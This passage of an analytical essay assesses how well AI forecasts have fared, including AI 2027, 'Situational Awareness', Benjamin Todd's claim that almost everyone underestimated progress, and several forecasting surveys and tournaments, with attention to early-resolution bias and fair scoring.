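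FutureSearch, whose forecasters contributed to AI 2027's timelines research, also made some looser matches. In the scenario, officials or managers push out "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027. FutureSearch compared this with the US defense secretary's decision in February 2026 to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A judge later blocked the decision. In both cases, concern about safety is treated as disloyalty, but the scenario involves individual employees rather than a whole company.

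Someone who starts from the news and searches a long scenario for parallels will usually find a few. FutureSearch acknowledged it couldn't measure how many details were right, and counted China's small role as evidence against the scenario. It moved its own date for superhuman coders by only a year, from 2032 to 2031. Someone who started from the text could have written down in April 2025 what would make each sentence correct, then had two people grade the results separately.

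### The estimate that put AI 2027 ahead

In November 2026 the scenario went from somewhat too fast to possibly too slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led Lifland and colleagues to estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. The scenario reaches that level of acceleration five months later. In February, the world had been furthest behind the scenario on uplift, a closely related measure.

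The estimate also counts against the group's more recent forecasts. As late as August, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7 in November 2026. If METR is right, that model underestimated the speed of progress, and someone who had given a 40% chance would be more than 3.3 bits ahead of it.

However, outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, and METR reported that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the historical rate, the five-month lead would shrink or disappear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also put events several months ahead of the scenario, but he was interpreting the same METR report, so this is not a second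 measurement.

Another measure, however, suggests that AI progress was behind the scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of the tasks that AI completes in the companies' own research. At an 80% success rate, the tasks in the scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the scenario implied.

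The gap is too large to ignore, but some of it may come from comparing different things. The scenario's task lengths are based on METR's benchmark. Real research tasks are messier, so AI could be on schedule on the benchmark and still be far behind on the work it is supposed to represent. The scenario's original graph also contained an error that made the predicted lengths grow too quickly. In February, AI's benchmark results were improving at 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace in a corrected version of the forecast.

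The numbers published up to August support the view, so far, that AI 2027 described the right direction but was somewhat too fast. METR's estimate suggests that the most important part of the scenario may be ahead of schedule, while Naam's comparison suggests that it is far behind. Several dated predictions will help settle the disagreement. The scenario predicts an uplift of 1.9 by the end of 2026, along with AI that succeeds 80% of the time on coding tasks that would take a person about three working weeks, and then a superhuman coder in March 2027. Each of these predictions can turn out too fast or too slow, and the last comes due in less than four months.

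### The authors' own dates

Events in 2027 will test the scenario, but they won't test its authors' forecasts in the same way. Kokotajlo and colleagues say on the scenario's page that 2027 was their most likely year when they published it, and that their medians were later. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and the others' were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

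This can lead readers to give the authors too much credit or blame. If the takeoff comes in 2029, the scenario will have been about two years early, but Kokotajlo's median will have been only a year off. If it comes in 2027, people will call the scenario vindicated, although most of the authors thought it would probably come later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for instance, was 2030.

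The authors' forecast distributions can settle how much credit each of them deserves. In August 2026 they gave these dates for an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
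| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that no such AI would exist by April 2030, and Lifland gave a little under 50%. If none exists by then, Lifland will be about 2.3 bits ahead. If one arrives by November 2027, Kokotajlo will be ahead by less than 2.3 bits, because Lifland gave that outcome more than 10%.

These forecasts are now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, which could bring early-resolution bias back. If a deliberate slowdown breaks that condition, a scorekeeper might cancel the forecast. The longer a milestone takes, the more time governments and companies have to slow development, so cancelling would mainly remove cases where the milestone had not come early. The remedy is to score each forecast as of the date the slowdown begins, counting the milestone as not having happened by then.

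### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay of June 2024 called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible". It also predicted huge investment in computing and an arms race between the US and China. A scorecard from its second anniversary graded eight of its claims:

| Claim | Verdict in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
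| Effective computing power grows about tenfold a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of projections |
| Open-source models fade and US companies keep a durable lead | Wrong |
| AGI arrives by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027–28 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion happens in 2027–29 | Too early |
| Superintelligence brings a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

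Three of the eight claims (38%) were on track. Excluding the four undecided claims, the rate was three of four (75%). The grader also discussed two claims outside the table that had gone less well. AI revenue was behind Aschenbrenner's projection, and progress had not felt like the shocking leap the essay described. Counting those two as misses would lower that rate to three of six (50%).

The claims about investment and computing deserve credit because, like the growth rates in Cotra's report, they could have turned out too high or too low. An audit after the first year found that individual models fell up to half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) above or below the projected line, which is equivalent to being up to six months early or late when growth is tenfold a year. But the four unresolved claims include the ones that made the essay famous, and correctly projecting how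 much companies would spend does not show that the spending will produce AGI by 2027.

The grader marked Aschenbrenner's claim about open-source models wrong because the best openly available Chinese models were only three to six months behind the leading ones. The claim holds on a narrower reading, in which he predicted only that the very best models would remain private. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's argument for treating AI secrets as a national asset depends on it. The grader would reverse the verdict only if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Publishing that condition in advance makes it harder for the grader to change the standard later.

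An earlier scorecard, produced by Claude in March 2026 at a user's request, listed a different claim as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had projected that annualized AI revenue would reach $100 billion by mid-2026, and the most generous estimate was $60 billion. A reader pointed out that it was not yet April. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, or 78% every three months. The projection may well have failed, since revenue was still behind in the June scorecard, but that scorecard used spring figures, and the projection should be checked against revenue at the end of June.

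The compiler of the March scorecard also changed its list after publication, adding a section on competition with China. Readers had complained that the scorecard gave too little space to this topic, which is central to the essay. The new section made the coverage fairer, but readers had already seen how events were going when they asked for more on China.

Aschenbrenner's AGI claim stays open until the end of 2027 unless it comes true first. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, which makes his date look more reasonable than it did to many people in 2024.

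Aschenbrenner's claim can't be scored precisely even after its deadline, because "strikingly plausible" is not a probability. If the phrase meant 20%, his Brier score will be 0.64 if AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and 0.04 if it doesn't. If it meant 60%, the scores will be 0.16 and 0.36. Supporters could choose the higher probability after a success and the lower one after a failure, so anyone who plans to score the claim should publish the probability they take it to mean before the end of 2027.

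## Testing claims that one group of forecasters did better

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly all had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who earned that name by forecasting geopolitics accurately, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly expected too much, and Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic. He thinks someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

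Groups can be easier to compare than individuals, because a survey can ask all of them the same questions at the same time. The comparison is fair only if a forecast that was too high was as likely to be shown wrong by the scoring date as one that was too low. Some of Todd's evidence meets that condition.

### Sorting Todd's evidence

Many of Todd's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). He joined the panel in August 2025, so he committed to formal forecasts before he knew the outcomes. The panel defines "expert" broadly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and 157 were economists or research staff at policy think tanks.

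These are the main items in Todd's comparison:

| Item | Forecast | Outcome | What an early reading can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% | Already due, so errors either way |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Only that a forecast was too low |
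| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by end of 2025 | Only that a forecast was too low |
| Length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 | Only that a forecast was too low |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Mainly that a forecast was too low |
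| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 | Only that a date was too late |

Only the forecast in the first row had come due when Todd wrote. The share of work tasks could have turned out below 4%, so it is a clean but modest example of people expecting too little.

The next three rows, like Cotra's forecast of task lengths, concern the best result so far. Such a result can prove early that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* points this out for LiveCodeBench Pro. The test's problems change, so later scores could be lower, but once GPT-5.2 had reached 33%, the question could only resolve at 33% or more. Revenue can fall, but the same applies while it is growing this fast.

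That matters less than it might, because Todd didn't count only the forecasts that had failed. He also reported that his own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high. The year was also nearly over. If the typical forecasts in those four rows had been sound medians, each would have had about a 50% chance of being passed by the end of December, yet all four were passed by October. If the four were independent, that would happen at most about 6% of the time. They share causes, so the true figure could be far higher, but the size of the misses also suggests the forecasts were too low. FrontierMath scores reached almost three times Todd's figure with three months to go.

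The panel's forecasts for 2030 are different because one that is too low can be proven wrong early, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong for another four years. The median expert expected 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 scored that soon after the survey closed, so that forecast was clearly too low.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a test as the same rate of progress as a rise from 2% to 4%, when the same rate would have doubled the score to 20%.

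### The mathematics forecast

The 2054 date, the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, looks like the worst forecast in Todd's article. It is also the one most exposed to early-resolution bias. If no AI had solved a famous problem by October 2026, that date would still have been 28 years away and nobody would have had reason to mention it.

If the median researcher thought a solution was equally likely each year until it came, a date of 2054 implied about a 4% chance of one by September 2026. An event with a 4% chance is surprising on its own, but these surveys cover many milestones. If researchers gave each of 32 unrelated milestones a 4% chance, at least one would happen 73% of the time. The fair test is to check the whole list, as Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* did for 32 milestones from a 2016 survey of 352 researchers. Six years after the survey,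 when the press was calling ChatGPT "shocking", the article judged that the researchers had got the pace of progress "just right".

A similar check of the 2024 survey might well be less favorable. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the Navier–Stokes proof was not an isolated piece of luck. But these results probably have a common cause, and they are strong evidence only about mathematics.

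Todd gave a Millennium Prize solution a 7% chance by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". His assessment is more sensible than the nearly perfect Brier score that 7% would get on LEAP's question as Dan Mayland reads it, because the Clay Institute will not have recognized the proof by then.

He also names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for it, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of how accurate his other forecasts are.

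### Company leaders

The claim that company leaders forecast well is harder to check. Their best-known forecasts come from interviews and conferences, where they don't have to answer the same questions as other forecasters or give probabilities. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. The forecast missed that deadline, but Todd's rule of thumb would extend it to as late as September 2026.

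But Todd worked out the rule after seeing the results, and letting a forecast take up to three times as long is very lenient. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes another of Amodei's forecasts from 2025, that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. If the same allowance applied to longer forecasts, that one could come true at the end of 2033 and still count as only a little optimistic. The rule may be good advice about short-range promises, but it needs testing on promises company leaders have made since October 2026.

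### The people who took AI seriously

In 2026 Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, made a related case for a community instead of a profession. As a journalist in 2015, he attended a conference of effective altruists and was dismayed by how much they talked about AI. He wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that did not exist might be distracting them from global health and animal welfare. He now considers this an obvious mistake and trusts the people who were worried much more. (He also works for Open Philanthropy, since renamed.)

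Matthews was wrong in 2015, and the people he disagreed with were right that AI could become hugely important. But early-resolution bias weakens this story as evidence of who can forecast dates. Matthews could write it in 2026 because AI had taken off. If AI had stalled, the believers could have said it was still early, and there would have been no moment to publish "The AI people have been wrong a lot". Matthews mentions a group that did worse, the Extropians, citing their record as a case of this kind of speculation "going badly wrong". A fair count would start with every community that was making bold technological forecasts in 2015.

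Some of his other evidence is better, because it concerns results for a fixed year. He notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, and that the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion. So the projection of a forecaster whom many people thought wildly bullish was still 20–26% too low.

Matthews also praises Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford for their predictions, made at the end of 2024, about AI in 2025. Both took part in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and finished 3rd and 14th out of 421. Their results are free of early-resolution bias because all the questions came due at the same time. But the success of two top finishers can't show that their community forecasts well, and the other 419 participants' results are more informative about that.

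### A survey that came due on one day

AI Digest asked its respondents what would be true at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers once the year was over:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
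| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark medians were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Forecasters expected about three-quarters of the actual gain on OSWorld and 57% of the actual gain on Cybench. Some had thought companies would be reluctant to report high Cybench scores, because these would suggest their models were dangerous.

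Their uncertainty about benchmarks was also roughly right. Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges contained it, but only 58% did for revenue.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By December, the three companies' total was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct starting value gives $19.2 billion, which is far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

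AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These add up to an expected 1.55 increases, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. If the questions were independent, the chance of all three increases would have been 12%, so this is a mild sign that the forecasters expected too few. A fourth question, on persuasion, had a median forecast of 40% but no answer, because OpenAI dropped the category. Counting it as a "no" raises the expected total to 1.95, which is still below the three increases that occurred.

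The FrontierMath forecasts show how judging such a survey too soon can mislead. Some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's score of 24% passed their median forecast for the end of 2025 before 2024 was over. At that point, the only visible error was that forecasts were too low. By the end of 2025, the forecasts made before o3 had proved about 30 percentage points too low, but those made after it were about 10 points too high, which nobody could have known in January.

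### Early against late forecasters

The survey also recorded when respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half expected them by 2030. Epoch AI compared this half with the rest on the AI research benchmarks:

| Expected date of human-level AI | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | 0.023 |
| After 2030 | 0.059 | 0.088 |

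Higher scores are better, so the late forecasters did slightly better. The difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

This test is fair because forecasters' views of 2030 didn't affect when their answers could be scored. Both groups forecast the same quantities, the results could fall above or below either group's forecasts, and scoring didn't have to wait for human-level AI. Forecasters with early timelines tended to expect higher benchmark scores, but the overall medians were close to the outcomes, so the higher and lower forecasts may have missed by similar amounts in opposite directions.

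The test can't show which group is right about human-level AI, partly because people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. One of their central disagreements is how much benchmark progress indicates progress towards human-level AI, and five good benchmark forecasts a year would not settle it.

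Nine in ten respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, so most of the half with later timelines expected it in the 2030s. The comparison therefore included very few people who expected it as late as 2070. AI Digest had recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and most had no more than a few years' experience in AI. A single year of related benchmarks is also a small sample, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference in skill between the groups.

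The survey qualifies Todd's "almost everyone". At the start of 2025, this unusually bullish group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, which proved right. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and most LEAP panelists were lower still, although he and they had more recent information and a later deadline.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

In fixed-date contests held well before 2025, forecasters had been too cautious about benchmarks. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, asked forecasters to predict what AI would score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was in the far upper tail of their forecasts.

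Reports of these contests disagree about who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress by more than the forecasters did, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters were furthest off and that machine learning researchers improved in the second year. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were good. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below what he expected, and the result on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell at the 66th.

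The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was broader. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. These are the probabilities that each group had given to four AI outcomes:

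| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of all four | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Average without the Olympiad | 12.2% | 30.0% |

The Olympiad question should be left out of the average because forecasters had to name the year in which AI would first win gold, so it could be scored in 2025 only because the event had happened. Removing it makes little difference, since on the three benchmarks the experts still gave the outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did.

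Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology because they were more optimistic. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts were further off. A group that expects fast change in every technology will do well wherever change is fast, even if it can't tell which technologies will change quickly. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

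The tournament offers a second check on whether short-run accuracy is associated with a particular long-run view. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' scores and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. Those estimates concern risk rather than the date of human-level AI, but the result is consistent with the AI Digest comparison.

### Training costs

One of the superforecasters' worst AI forecasts was their median of $35 million for the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Rose Hadshar found in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that this was already too low in 2023. Some forecasters had estimated the current cost and added a modest increase, but training costs had long been growing much faster than that.

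Cotra's report had assumed that the most expensive run in 2025 would cost $1 billion, more than ten times the estimated cost of the most expensive run as of 2023. Cotra had become more doubtful about that figure in 2022. But Hadshar could not yet say which forecast would prove less accurate, because 2025 was still two years away. The superforecasters' forecast for 2024 was wrong, and that result is final because the year is over.

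People can forecast the cost of the most expensive AI training run reasonably well. For the first year to resolve on Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the answer was $178 million. The forecasters' median of $127.7 million was too low, but the result was inside the middle half of their distribution.

Hadshar also put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, mainly because the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to double every 8.4 years instead of every 2.5. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with the computing needed for a given result halving every 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5. A later estimate from historical data was 0.75 years. The comparison is rough because the superforecasters forecast only image recognition.

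The errors on training costs therefore weaken the case for a date like 2090, but they don't refute the superforecasters' own long-range views, which did not come from this model and are still unresolved. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and five AI experts a median of 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that general AI exists. The experts will gain 3.2 bits on the superforecasters if he does so tomorrow, while the superforecasters will gain 0.12 bits, years from now, if he never does.

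### Progress that people overestimated

Forecasts of AI have also erred in the other direction. Javier Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 resolved questions from the set Open Philanthropy had commissioned. For each question, he calculated the percentage of the forecast distribution that lay below the actual value. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentages should spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many questions, and in this tournament they did.

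The even spread combined two opposite errors. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts for economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly high, but no more than chance could explain. When a forecast was too bullish, the result usually fell below the forecast's 10th percentile.

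Prieto doubts that all of these quantities measure AI progress. One computing question concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. So the overestimates don't cancel out the benchmark result, but they are a reason to ask what a group was forecasting before concluding that it was too slow.

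The State of AI Report's one-year predictions need the same question. Their accuracy is 57% if the partly right ones get half credit. An analysis of the predictions made up to 2024 found large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Graded | Accuracy, with half credit |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 75% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

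Most of the team's predictions are that something will happen within a year. If it happens sooner than the team expected, the prediction still counts as a hit, so the record can show excessive optimism but almost never excessive caution. The team's 23 misses in 69 predictions therefore don't establish that it tended to expect too much. One of the overly optimistic misses was its 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. Its prediction that investment in humanoid robots would fade, which it calls its worst recent miss, is an exception because it was too pessimistic.

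### How much of the claim survives

Even excluding the Olympiad, the Millennium problem and the forecasts for 2030, there is good evidence that most groups underestimated progress on benchmarks. It comes from fixed-date questions answered between 2019 and 2025, and superforecasters did badly in several separate contests. People also underestimated AI revenue, including the bullish respondents to AI Digest. Even AI 2027, which predicted somewhat too fast a pace in other areas, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

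"Almost everyone was too slow" fairly describes forecasts of AI models' capabilities and revenue, with the AI Digest benchmark medians as a notable exception, but not forecasts of their wider effects. AI Digest's respondents expected three times as much public concern as there was. Todd adds that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and they were right.

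People who give early dates for human-level AI are not necessarily better forecasters. The one survey that compared them directly with people who gave later dates found no significant difference. LEAP's questions about the end of 2026 resolve in less than four weeks. Scorekeepers will then be able to count the forecasts that were too high, possibly including Todd's $225 billion, as well as those that were too low.
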